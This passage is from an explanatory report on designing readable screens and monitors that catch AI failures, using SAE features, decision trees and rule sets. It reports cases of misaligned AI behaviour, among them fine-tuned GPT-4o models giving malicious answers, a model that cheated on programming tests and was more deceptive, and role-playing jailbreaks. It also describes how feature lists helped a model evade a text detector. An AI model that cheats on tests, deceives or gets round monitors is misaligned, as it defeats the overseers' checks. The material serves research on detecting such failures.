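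The same arithmetic shows that the activations also contain some information about the other failures. Even if the probe on raw activations ranked every "keys" failure perfectly, the remaining failures would have to rank above a random success about 77% of the time for the probe to reach 0.929. This information is spread over dozens of features, so no single threshold can capture it.

### A feature that separates whole models

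A screen can also sort whole models instead of single prompts or goals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. A model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, when a user asked one such version of GPT-4o for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

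The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. Then they "steered" the original model with each one, adding the feature's direction to the activations to see how the answers changed. The tenth feature on the list had the strongest effect and made GPT-4o talk like a comic-book villain. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature.

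The rise in this one feature's activation separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones across the fine-tuning subjects that Wang and colleagues examined, so a suitable threshold would have caught every misaligned model with no false alarms. Activations on a single test prompt were often enough to tell the models apart, especially if the prompt was designed to bring out bad behaviour.

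When the team artificially activated the feature in the original model, the model became better at predicting the bad answers in every incorrect-advice dataset. Training on such data therefore directly rewards activating the feature, which plausibly explains why so many different datasets raise it. This is some evidence that the failures share a mechanism, and there was no such evidence for the "keys" feature.

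But the researchers found the feature with the help of misaligned models from the same set, so the perfect score does not come from an independent test. They also describe their case as relatively easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, a language model could grade it, and it appeared without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so one would expect the misalignment to be among the largest changes inside the model.

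Some versions of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data, including harmless data, gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, so a screen based on it would miss them. Wang and colleagues suspect a different effect, because the answers were often half garbled and less clearly malicious. When they excluded models that were more than slightly incoherent, misalignment fell below 1%. Whether these models count as missed failures depends on whether an operator cares about harmful answers from an incoherent model.

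Another version of GPT-4o, which learned to cheat on programming tests, scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than a comparison model in other tests. The toxic persona feature rose in this model, though less than in the models trained on bad advice. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas the main test showed misalignment only when 25% of the data was bad for health advice and 75% for code. Flags on these models are false alarms if the main test defines failure, but they are the most valuable flags if the operator wants an early warning. A builder has to decide what counts as failure before setting the threshold, because the labels in step 1 depend on it.

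The same feature can screen single prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play an unscrupulous character, while others present a harmful request as fiction or historical research. The feature's peak activation distinguished role-playing jailbreaks from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. This separation is useful for studying role-playing jailbreaks, but it means that the other kinds usually score lower, so a high threshold would let many of them through.

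One feature may not play this part in every model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four smaller open models. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a feature much like the toxic persona, and steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt. One led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid rules about gender, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues did not test any of these features as a screen. If misaligned versions of Gemma 2 differ in which of the three features is active, a threshold on one of them would miss some of the models.

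### How much one topic can catch

The features so far have been measurements of an agent's moves or a model's activations. A topic label is much simpler, because the rule flags every question on the topic. The topics that Stringham and colleagues marked as error-prone show how many failures such a rule can catch. Their dataset has 4,900 school maths problems that people sorted into 49 skills.

| Model and questions | Error-prone topics | Share of all errors they cover | Average per topic |
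|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths | 5 | 37.6% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, health | 2 | 36.7% | 18.4% |

A single topic covers roughly a tenth or a fifth of the errors. An 11.2% share is large for one skill out of 49, but a screen that flags only that skill would still miss eight errors in nine. The remaining errors are spread thinly over skills at which the model is usually right. Flagging those skills too would raise coverage, but most of the added flags would be false alarms.

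These figures depend on how people divided the problems into topics, and the result applies only to these 49 skills. A label that describes the model's difficulty more closely than a school curriculum does, such as "problems with more than four steps", might cover more errors than any of them. The researchers also left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, because it would have skewed the comparison. A rule that flagged only that skill would have perfect precision on this dataset.

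### When one threshold can suffice

One threshold can be enough when most failures have to pass through a single condition that the feature measures. In the grid world, the layout guarantees such a condition, which is the last step in from a neighbouring square. With the toxic persona feature, the condition seems to come from the way models learn from bad advice, so the screen worked for models trained on bad advice but was unreliable for others. In the GPT-2 audit, most failures shared a word because one of the eight objects happened to be "the keys", and the screen would have caught nothing if that object had not been on the list.

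A builder can look for a shared condition by comparing the failures below the threshold with the harmless cases below it. If the feature still tends to be higher on the failures, a lower threshold will catch more of them with an acceptable number of false alarms. In the grid world, moving the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3 adds false alarms on about 13% of the harmless goals that had passed but catches about 29 of the 47 missed failures, or 62%. In the GPT-2 audit, the feature was inactive on all 19 missed failures and on 236 of the 239 successes, so lowering the threshold could not separate them.

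The condition must also be uncommon among harmless cases. Suppose a language-model agent can move money only through one payment tool. A rule that flags every use of that tool catches all payment fraud, but it also flags every legitimate payment. To be useful, the rule needs a second test, such as whether the agent has paid that recipient before.

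## Adding splits: shallow decision trees and rule sets

A builder can write some two-test rules by hand, such as one that flags an action if it is a payment and the agent has never paid that recipient before. For most failures, the second test is less obvious. When there are hundreds or thousands of candidate features, builders usually let an algorithm choose the tests and cap their number so that a person can still read the result.

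### How a tree grows

A decision tree starts with all the labelled cases in one group. The algorithm tries every feature (and, for a numeric feature, every threshold) and splits the group with the test whose answer is most informative about failure. The usual measure is information gain, also known as mutual information. If a share *p* of a group's cases are failures, the group's entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

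Entropy is 0 if all the cases in a group have the same outcome and 1 if half of them are failures. The gain from a split is the entropy of the original group minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two new groups.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs failed, which gives an entropy of 0.469. A test that puts 80 of the failures in a group of 200 runs has a gain of 0.140. A test that puts 60 of them in a group of 500 has a gain of only 0.003, so the algorithm picks the first test.

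The tree-building algorithm then repeats the search for the best split inside each new group, where a different feature may be best, and stops at a depth the builder sets. The screen flags every case that ends up in a final group, or leaf, with a failure rate above some cutoff. The usual default is 50%, but hardly any leaf reaches that when failures are rare, so the builder has to choose a lower cutoff.

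### Features that matter only together

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best single test without checking what later tests could add. It can therefore miss two features that matter only in combination.

Suppose a warehouse robot picks up objects that are either heavy or fragile, using either a soft or a firm grip. It sometimes drops heavy objects when its grip is soft and crushes fragile ones when its grip is firm. The four combinations of object and grip are equally common, and the table gives their failure rates.

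| | Heavy object | Fragile object |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft grip** | 2% | 0% |
| **Firm grip** | 0% | 2% |

The failure rate is 1% for soft grips, firm grips, heavy objects and fragile objects. Splitting on either feature alone therefore gains nothing, and the algorithm either stops or splits on an irrelevant feature that looks slightly better by chance. A tree that tested the grip and then the object would put every failure in the mismatched half of the picks, but the greedy search chooses each split by its immediate gain, and the first split in that tree has none.

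Exact cancellation like this is probably unusual. When a failure needs two features together, as in the bioweapon tree of Bricken and colleagues, each feature normally has some gain by itself. A prompt that mentions a dangerous pathogen is more likely to be harmful than one that doesn't, even before checking whether it also mentions aerosols. But effects that partly cancel leave a weak signal, which is hard to distinguish from noise when there are only a few dozen failures.

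Filtering the features beforehand doesn't help if the filter uses the same measure. Before growing trees to describe an image classifier's errors, Singla and colleagues kept only the 20 features with the highest mutual information with failure. That step would have removed grip and object type. Testing all pairs is possible for small sets of features, but the 24,576 SAE features that Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched form about 302 million pairs, and many of those would separate a few dozen failures by chance. If the builder already suspects a mismatch, defining "the grip does not suit the object" as a single feature takes much less work.

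### How many causes a shallow tree can reach

Even if the algorithm finds the best possible tests, a shallow tree may not have room for enough of them. Suppose each failure has one cause and switches on only the yes-or-no feature specific to that cause. In ordinary cases, all of these features are off.

Every ordinary case then answers "no" to every test, so all ordinary cases follow the same path to the same leaf. In a tree of depth *d*, that path has at most *d* tests. If a failure's feature is among them, the failure answers "yes" and leaves the path, and the screen can flag it without any false alarms. If its feature is not among them, the failure gives the same answers as an ordinary case and ends up in the same leaf. The screen could flag that leaf only by flagging every ordinary case too. In the sum over causes, each tested cause therefore contributes its full share and every other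 cause contributes nothing:

coverage ≤ combined share of the *d* most common causes

With ten equally common causes, a tree of depth three covers at most 30% of failures, and a tree of depth five at most 50%. A full tree of depth three has seven tests, but four of them apply only to failures that an earlier test has already separated. Coverage can be much higher if a few causes dominate. If each cause is half as common as the one before, three tests cover about 88% of failures.

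Real failures will rarely fit these assumptions, and relaxing them usually raises the limit. Several causes may share a feature, so that a single test covers them all. In Dash's grid worlds, for example, different routes to failure all lower local goal support. A failure may also switch on more than one feature. If each failure switched on two of the ten features at random, three tests would catch 53% of failures instead of 30%.

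A tree can also reach more causes if it first sorts the ordinary cases. Suppose five of the causes occur only in coding tasks and the other five only in conversations. If the tree first tests for the type of task, it can then test for different causes on each side. At depth three it reaches two causes on each side, or 40% of failures, and at depth five it reaches four on each side, or 80%. But if every cause occurs in both types of task, the first test doesn't help.

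Some departures from the calculation's assumptions make the results worse. A feature that detects only part of its cause lowers coverage, and one that sometimes fires on ordinary cases adds false alarms, which the calculation leaves out.

### Trees over image features

In 2020, Singla and colleagues applied shallow trees to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They took their features from a version of the network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the image, because people can more easily recognise what such features respond to. They analysed each class separately and limited the trees to depth three, partly because people can keep only a few items in mind at once.

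ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the purses. The best split used a feature that seems to respond to buckles. Among purses with a low value on this feature, the error rate was 41.8%, and this group held 64.1% of all the errors. The share of purses in the group follows from these figures:

0.641 × 0.309 / 0.418 = 47%

As a screen, the split would catch 64% of the errors by flagging almost half of the images, including about 40% of those that the model got right. Among images that the model called Rhodesian ridgebacks (a dog breed), a similar split on the absence of a collar would catch 46% of the errors by flagging 30% of the images.

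This would be a poor screen, but Singla and colleagues say they wanted to guide engineers, not predict failures. An engineer who learns that the model relies on buckles can collect photos of purses without buckles, even though most of those photos cause no error. In another of their examples, a leaf has an error rate of 45%, compared with 20% overall. With a cutoff of 50%, the tree would never predict a failure, so its coverage would be zero, but the leaf would still be useful to an engineer.

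Extra depth helped with this task, but not for every network. The team tested 1,000 classes. A class passed if its most important leaf held more than a fifth of the errors and had an error rate more than ten percentage points above the class average. When the team grouped images by their true class, 60% of classes passed at depth one and 90% at depth three. For the more robust network, the share fell from 98% to 90%, perhaps because the additional splits spread the same errors over more leaves.

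Singla and colleagues name rarity as the most important reason shallow trees can't account for every failure. They used ImageNet's training photos, about 1,300 per class, because the validation set has only 50 per class. If one photo in 10,000 caused an error, a class of 1,300 would contain 0.13 errors on average, so a tree would usually have no errors to separate from the correct predictions.

They also tested whether people could read the trees. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each inspected two trees of depth two. Ten could describe the features in both trees. The other four could do so for only one, sometimes because a feature combined two things, such as sky and wires. People therefore can't read even a short tree if they can't tell what its features represent.

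### Leaves with only a few failures

Each split leaves fewer failures to base the next one on. A rule or leaf that covers few training cases, known as a "small disjunct", tends to be wrong more often than one that covers many.

In *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011, first published in 2003), Weiss and Provost measured how this affects rare classes. They grew trees on 26 two-class datasets and compared the rarer class with the more common one.

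| Average over 26 datasets | Rarer class | More common class |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases per leaf | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Predictions of this class that were wrong | 33.9% | 13.8% |
| Cases of this class that the tree got wrong | 41.4% | 10.1% |

The trees missed about 41% of the rarer cases. Small leaves explain only part of this. Even a random leaf is right more often when it predicts the common class, because more cases belong to that class. An algorithm that maximises accuracy also loses little by missing rare cases. And the training data may contain no examples of some causes, in which case no leaf can represent them. Even in the most uneven dataset, the rarer class made up 3.9% of cases, far more than one failure in 10,000 runs.

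*A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (Branco, Torgo and Ribeiro, 2015) reports that errors concentrate in small disjuncts, the rules that cover few training cases, even when the classes are balanced, and more so when they are not. Pruning, which removes branches that seem to add little, does not appear to be effective against this when one class is rare. Training on a more balanced sample reduces the concentration. Another option is to choose splits by a measure such as the Hellinger distance, which compares how failures and harmless cases divide between the two sides of a split and is insensitive to how rare the failures are.

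Because precision depends on the base rate, balanced training data also makes the leaves look more precise than they are. A leaf with 50 failures and one harmless run from a balanced sample appears to have 98% precision, but its precision is only about 0.5% if one run in 10,000 is a failure. When Weiss and Provost trained on balanced data, correcting for the difference in base rates gave an average relative reduction of 10.6% in the error rate.

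No correction can make up for having too few failures. Suppose only three failures remain in a group, and each of 24,576 features fires on a random 5% of cases. About three of these features would fire on all three failures by chance. Each would seem to indicate a new cause, but would catch only 5% of the next failures of that kind.

### Searching for a box

A tree-building algorithm fixes each split without showing how a slightly different one would have changed the result. Scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert described in 2010 as a method for policy analysis, lets analysts compare such alternatives. They run a simulation under many combinations of uncertain assumptions, mark the runs in which a policy fails, and look for a "box" that contains many of the failures and few other runs. A box is a set of ranges for a few inputs, such as "fuel prices below this level and demand above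 that one".

The search starts with a box that contains every case. At each step, it peels a thin slice, often about 5% of the remaining cases, off one side of the box. It chooses the slice whose removal most increases the failure rate inside. This produces a long series of shrinking boxes. The analyst plots them by coverage and density (another name for precision), along with the number of inputs each box restricts. They can see, for example, that a third condition would raise density only slightly while losing many failures, and choose a box with two. To look for another cause, they remove the cases inside the chosen box and start again.

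Small steps use up the data slowly. Peeling 5% at a time takes about 90 steps to get down to 1% of the cases, whereas a tree that halves its groups gets there in seven splits. Many of the 90 steps only tighten an existing condition, so the final box may still have just two or three conditions. But peeling is also greedy, so it would struggle, as a tree would, with the robot's grip and object type, because no single slice changes the failure rate.

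### Rule sets and the cost of each clause

A rule set can cover ten causes with ten clauses of one condition each, such as "flag the run if it disables logging, or if it deletes a backup". The same screen written as a tree would be ten levels deep, although a person could read it as a checklist. A depth limit therefore doesn't restrict a rule set's coverage as it does a tree's. The limits on a rule set are how many clauses people are willing to read and how many false alarms reviewers can handle.

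Adding a clause can only increase the number of failures and harmless runs flagged. Suppose a million runs include 100 failures from ten causes, which account for 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them. Suppose also that each clause catches every failure from one cause and flags 0.1% of the harmless runs, with no overlap between clauses.

| Clauses | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision of the last clause added |
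|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 65 | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 85 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The tenth clause raises as many false alarms as the first but catches only one failure. A builder with a fixed review budget should start with the clauses that catch the most failures per false alarm and stop when the budget runs out. This will usually leave out the rarest causes, even if someone has written a good rule for them. If those causes are also the most harmful, the builder should weight failures by harm instead of counting them equally.

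Rule sets have another advantage over trees when their clauses contain several conditions. Take the rule "flag if A and B, or if C and D". A tree has to start with one of the features, say A. It then has to test C and D in two places, on the branch where A is absent and on the branch where A is present but B is not. The tree therefore contains six tests, compared with four conditions in the rule set, and its longest path has four tests. Researchers call this the replicated subtree problem.

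In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) compared the size of trees and rule sets built to explain why an aircraft autopilot and a network traffic manager failed some automated tests. With the settings of an earlier method, trees produced 40% more rules than a rule learner, and 10% more conditions. The comparison doesn't show which approach misses more failures, and neither the autopilot nor the traffic manager was a learned system. Across all their test systems, the team's rule models caught 88% of failures on average, with a precision of 72%.

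Many of the rules made sense to people who knew the systems. One autopilot rule predicted failure to reach the target altitude if the nose pointed steeply down and the throttle was almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described unrealistic tests rather than possible faults in the autopilot. A rule for the network flagged tests in which the combined traffic of three priority classes exceeded 75% of their combined maximum. A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience said he could not have formulated it from his own tests. The rule needs only one condition because the team had included sums of traffic among the features. A tree that could test only one class at a time would need many splits to approximate it.

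Jodat and colleagues also found that none of the 47 confirmed autopilot rules could be learned from their initial tests alone. Learning the rules required the further tests that their search generated. A builder with a simulator can also generate more tests for causes with too few known failures, but production logs can't supply extra failures on demand.

Rule learners have their own version of the small-disjunct problem. Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck (2023) explain in *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* that most rule learners find one good rule, remove the cases it covers, and search for the next rule among the remaining cases. Later rules therefore depend on less and less data. Their method instead searches for the best rule for each training case and keeps all the data throughout. It was more accurate on average than established rule learners, but it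 produces much larger rule sets, and they concede that the meaning of a whole set is hard to grasp. A reviewer could still read the rule that flagged a particular case, but it would be much harder to tell what the whole set misses.

### A rule set that watches an agent

The rules so far are applied once per case, but a language-model agent may take hundreds of steps, and an operator may want to stop a failing run before it ends. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn a rule set for this purpose. Whether the rule set fires at each step depends on what the agent has done so far. A typical condition is that the agent has repeated a failed action at least eight times in the last 50 steps.

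Successful agents also run into errors, so a single firing of the rule set means little. The method instead tracks the share of steps so far on which the rule set has fired, from step 50 to step 500 of each training run. It then searches for a rule set that keeps this share high throughout failing runs and low throughout successful ones. The search changes one rule or condition at a time and sometimes accepts a change that brings no immediate benefit. This gives it some chance of finding conditions that matter only in combination, which a greedy tree would miss.

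Chen and colleagues chose from 5,356 conditions, based on suggestions from a language model, and allowed up to eight rules. The search chose seven rules with ten distinct conditions. The share never fell below 0.88 in at least 59 of the 146 failing training runs, and it never rose above 0.68 in at least 31 of the 34 successful ones. To get this gap, the settings allowed the search to miss up to 60% of the failing runs.

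During a new run, the monitor keeps a running total of evidence that the agent is failing. The total starts at 1, and the monitor stops the run when it reaches 100. With the values used in the experiment, each step on which the rule set fires multiplies the total by about 1.07, and each step on which it does not fire multiplies the total by about 0.77, so one step without a firing cancels about four firings. Even if the rule set fires at every step, the total takes 73 steps to reach 100. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that is wasting computing time, but it is too long to stop an agent that deletes a database at step 10.

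Chen and colleagues prove upper limits on the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded and on the chance of missing one that fails. Each limit is the sum of two terms, one for errors in learning the rules and one for misleading evidence during the new run. Raising the evidence threshold lowers the limit on false stops but raises the limit on misses. For example, with a hypothetical learning term of 2% for false stops, a threshold of 100 would limit false stops to 3%, and a threshold of 20 would limit them to 7%. As the threshold keeps rising, the limit on misses approaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

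The proofs assume that new runs resemble old runs with the same outcome, whether failure or success, and that leaving out one training run doesn't change the monitor's behaviour much. The simplified formula for the limit on misses starts from the share of failing runs that the search could give up on, so with that share set to 60%, it can't guarantee catching more than 40% of failures.

The team tested the monitor on a coding agent that used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, to fix software bugs. Of the 120 held-out runs, 98 failed. The monitor stopped 29 of the failed runs (30%) and 3 of the 22 successful ones (14%), which saved 34% of the tokens. Among the runs it let continue, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all runs.

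This saving is useful when four runs in five fail, but if one run in 10,000 failed, only about one in 4,600 stopped runs would be a failure. The false-alarm rate is based on only 22 successful runs, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

Some of the rules are also harder to interpret than their length suggests. One fires when it is false that the agent made at most two tool errors in a five-step window that ended eight steps ago. The software treats any condition about a window as false until the window is full, so this rule fires on each of the first 12 steps of every run, whatever the agent does. Another rule fires if the agent has repeated fewer than 32 failed actions so far and repeated fewer than two actions of any kind in its first 50 steps. Both conditions are easy to check, but they seem to describe a run that is going well, so it is hard to say why they should be a sign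 of failure. This rule was still active when the monitor stopped one of the three successful runs.

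## Choosing between a readable screen and an opaque detector

Some of the rules that Chen and colleagues learned for their coding agent were hard to interpret, and the monitor built on them still missed 70% of the failing runs. An operator with such a screen might do better with an opaque detector, such as a probe or a second language model that reads every transcript. The choice depends on how many more failures the opaque detector catches for the same number of false alarms, and on how much the operator needs a rule that people can check.

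### What readability costs

To measure how much more the readable screen misses, a builder runs both detectors on the same labelled cases and sets their thresholds so that both flag the same share of harmless cases. Here is an invented result for 100 failures not used to train either detector, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Opaque detector flags it | Opaque detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
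| **Readable screen flags it** | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| **Readable screen passes it** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The readable screen's coverage is 15 percentage points lower than the opaque detector's here. With only 100 failures, the true difference could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points. If the builder had tested each detector on its own sample of 100 failures, the range would be wider, from 2 to 28 points, because one sample might happen to contain easier failures. The table also shows five failures that only the readable screen catches, so replacing it with the opaque detector would mean missing those.

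A readable screen usually applies a few yes-or-no tests to named features, while an opaque detector computes a long weighted sum of raw activations. Training both kinds of rule on both kinds of input shows whether the rule or the input causes the screen to miss more failures. If the named features are the cause, adding more tests will not help much.

### When AUC and coverage disagree

Researchers often publish an AUC instead of coverage at a fixed false-alarm rate, and the two can favour different detectors. Suppose a readable rule flags 60% of failures and 0.1% of harmless runs but doesn't rank the runs it passes, so an operator who wants more flags can only pick extra runs at random. An opaque detector scores every run. Its scores for failures and harmless runs follow bell curves of the same width, with failures scoring two standard deviations higher on average. The opaque detector has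 the higher AUC, 0.92 against 0.80, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it catches only about 14% of failures.

| False-alarm rate | Coverage of the readable rule | Coverage of the opaque detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.0% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
| 5% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 87.7% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 97.7% |

The two curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. AUC is the average coverage over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, so the rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. With 100 failures in a million runs and time to review about 1,000 false alarms, the rule catches 60 failures and the opaque detector catches 14.

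Such reversals also happen in practice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes had a higher average AUC than Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta prompted to do the same job, but Llama caught more of the high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

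AUC can also make a readable detector look better than it would be in use. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors of machine-written text. One, gram2vec, uses more than 930 countable properties of a text, such as punctuation marks and function words. On documents like those used to train it, gram2vec had an AUC of 81.9%, compared with 75.8% for Binoculars, an off-the-shelf detector based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, gram2vec caught 36.2% of the machine-written documents and Binoculars caught 56.0%.

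### SAE features against raw activations

The bioweapon classifiers that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024 are an early test of both differences, the input and the form of the rule. The team trained them on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and the "human" set. With logistic regression, SAE features and raw activations performed about equally well. Features did better on the synthetic sets when the team used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, but for Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations were slightly ahead on the human set. Features most clearly outperformed raw activations on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90.

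The team also grew decision trees of various depths and chose a depth of five because it worked best on held-out synthetic prompts. The trees did worse than logistic regression on the same features, so putting the rule in a short form itself hurt performance. But trees on SAE features did better than trees on raw activations. This makes sense because a tree tests one number at a time, and a single raw activation rarely corresponds to a concept. Logistic regression relies less on the SAE because it uses a weighted sum, which can capture a concept spread across many activations.

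Readability had one practical benefit, which was that it helped the team discover the misleading formatting feature. That feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. But the team compared the classifiers by AUC, so the results don't show how many dangerous prompts a tree would miss at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods on raw activations,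 including logistic regression and small neural networks.

They considered a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to this practitioner's options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. It also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In head-to-head comparisons, logistic regression on raw activations beat SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and usually beat them when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

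SAE probes in the comparison did better the more features they used, so this also bears on how short a rule can be. Some of the unreadable baselines were as good as the SAE at exposing misleading patterns in the data, which weakens the case for using SAEs to find mistakes.

The rare class made up at least 5% of cases in these experiments. The average test set had 1,945 cases, so at the 5% rate it would contain about 97 cases of the rare class and 1,848 others. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then allow only about two false alarms, too few to set a threshold reliably. The study therefore doesn't show which method would catch more failures at a rate of one in 10,000.

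Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to screening. They tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data, and SAEs did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the raw activations. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Two team members also worked on the study of 113 tasks, so the two results are not fully independent.

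Dugan and colleagues report more favourable results, and they do give coverage at a fixed false-alarm rate. They made an opaque detector by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to recognise machine-written text. They then trained SAEs on the detector's activations and had a language model describe each feature. They kept only the features whose descriptions predicted reasonably well how strongly the features would fire, and trained a logistic regression on those. They built a second classifier the same way from Gemma 2 2B without fine-tuning. The table gives each detector's coverage at a 5% false-alarm rate. COLING and RAID are public collections of human-written and machine-written text.

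| Detector | COLING, similar to training | COLING, first new set | COLING, second new set | RAID, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model (opaque) | 98.9% | 77.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Described features of the fine-tuned model | 96.7% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Described features of the original model | 81.4% | 92.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| gram2vec | 36.2% | 45.3% | 33.6% | 43.6% |

The first two rows come closest to directly measuring how much performance a detector loses when it is made readable, because both detectors rely on the same fine-tuned model. On RAID, switching to described features lowered the AUC by only 1.6 points, from 93.6% to 92.0%, but lowered coverage by 10.4 points, a much larger loss than the AUC alone would suggest.

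The third row suggests that readable features can raise coverage on new kinds of text, but the gain may come from the original model rather than from the features. The comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the model's raw activations, which might do equally well or better. Dugan and colleagues themselves suspect that the original model learned to represent machine-written text before anyone trained it to detect such text.

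These classifiers are also less readable than a short tree because they add up many features, and a reviewer sees a list of those that contributed most to a decision. Some feature descriptions are very specific. In a separate experiment on academic peer reviews, one feature fired on double colons after bold headings and appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. In an informal check, about half of the sampled features had nearly perfect descriptions, but the rest fired on fewer cases than their descriptions implied, so a reader would expect the screen to catch cases that it misses.

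A readable list also helps anyone who wants to evade the detector. When Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to make machine-written texts sound more human, at most 8.7% passed as human. When the model also received the active features and their descriptions over three rounds, 60% to 100% passed. They take this as evidence that the lists are fairly complete, but an operator who publishes such a list should expect people to use it to evade the detector.

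### Does readability have to cost anything?

Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones if the data are structured and have meaningful features. An operator's logs may meet this condition. A transcript meets it only to the extent that its SAE features are reliable, and a probe on raw activations may detect a cause of failure that no SAE feature represents.

Rudin says that simple and complex algorithms tend to perform about equally well on suitable data. Similar overall performance is weaker evidence of similar performance on rare failures, because these hardly affect accuracy. They affect AUC more, but if one cause produces 2% of the failures, a detector that catches those failures and one that ignores them would differ by at most one point of AUC, so they could look almost equal. To test Rudin's claim on rare failures, a builder would have to compare the share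 of failures each detector catches at the same low false-alarm rate, if possible for each cause.

Simple features sometimes match opaque ones even by this measure. Gram2vec caught at least 99.7% of the machine-written peer reviews at a false-alarm rate of 1%, practically the same as the fine-tuned model. Dugan and colleagues suspect that quirks of the dataset made the task artificially easy. Real failures will sometimes leave similarly obvious traces, but not dependably.

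Rudin also gives a reason to expect that a good simple model exists. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. With rare failures, many models will often fit, because a few dozen examples rule out few of them. But models that agree on those examples may disagree on the next ones. In the GPT-2 audit, regenerating the prompts changed which feature ranked first. A short rule that matches an opaque detector on the known failures therefore needs to be tested on new ones, and so does the detector.

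A simple model is less likely to perform well when failures have several causes. A shallow tree runs into its depth limit, and a rule set needs enough known failures from each cause to support a clause for it. Choosing a readable model therefore tends to sacrifice the least accuracy when most failures share one condition, as in Dash's grid worlds.

Rudin points out that people build models iteratively. When they can read a model, they notice mistakes in the data, fix them and train again, and the improvement may outweigh any initial performance gap between algorithms. This is plausible for false alarms, because reviewers see every flagged run and can work out which clause of the rule caused the error. It works less well for missed failures, because nobody reviews the runs that the screen passes. A builder has to find some of the misses by other means before a readable rule can help explain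 them.

### Additive scores and extra terms

There is some middle ground between a short rule and a black box. An additive score gives each named feature *z* a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + …

Nobody can take in hundreds of weights at once, but a reviewer can see exactly how much each feature contributed to an additive score for one decision. An additive score also avoids the depth limit of a tree. If ten causes each have their own feature, each feature can have enough weight to push the score over the threshold by itself. Several weak clues can also add up to reveal a failure, but several harmless oddities in one run may cross the threshold too.

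An additive score can't represent a failure that depends purely on a mismatch. The warehouse robot fails with a soft grip on a heavy object or a firm grip on a fragile one. The two failing combinations contain the same four properties as the two safe ones, so the two failing scores add up to the same total as the two safe scores. The failing scores therefore can't both be above the threshold while the safe ones are both below it.

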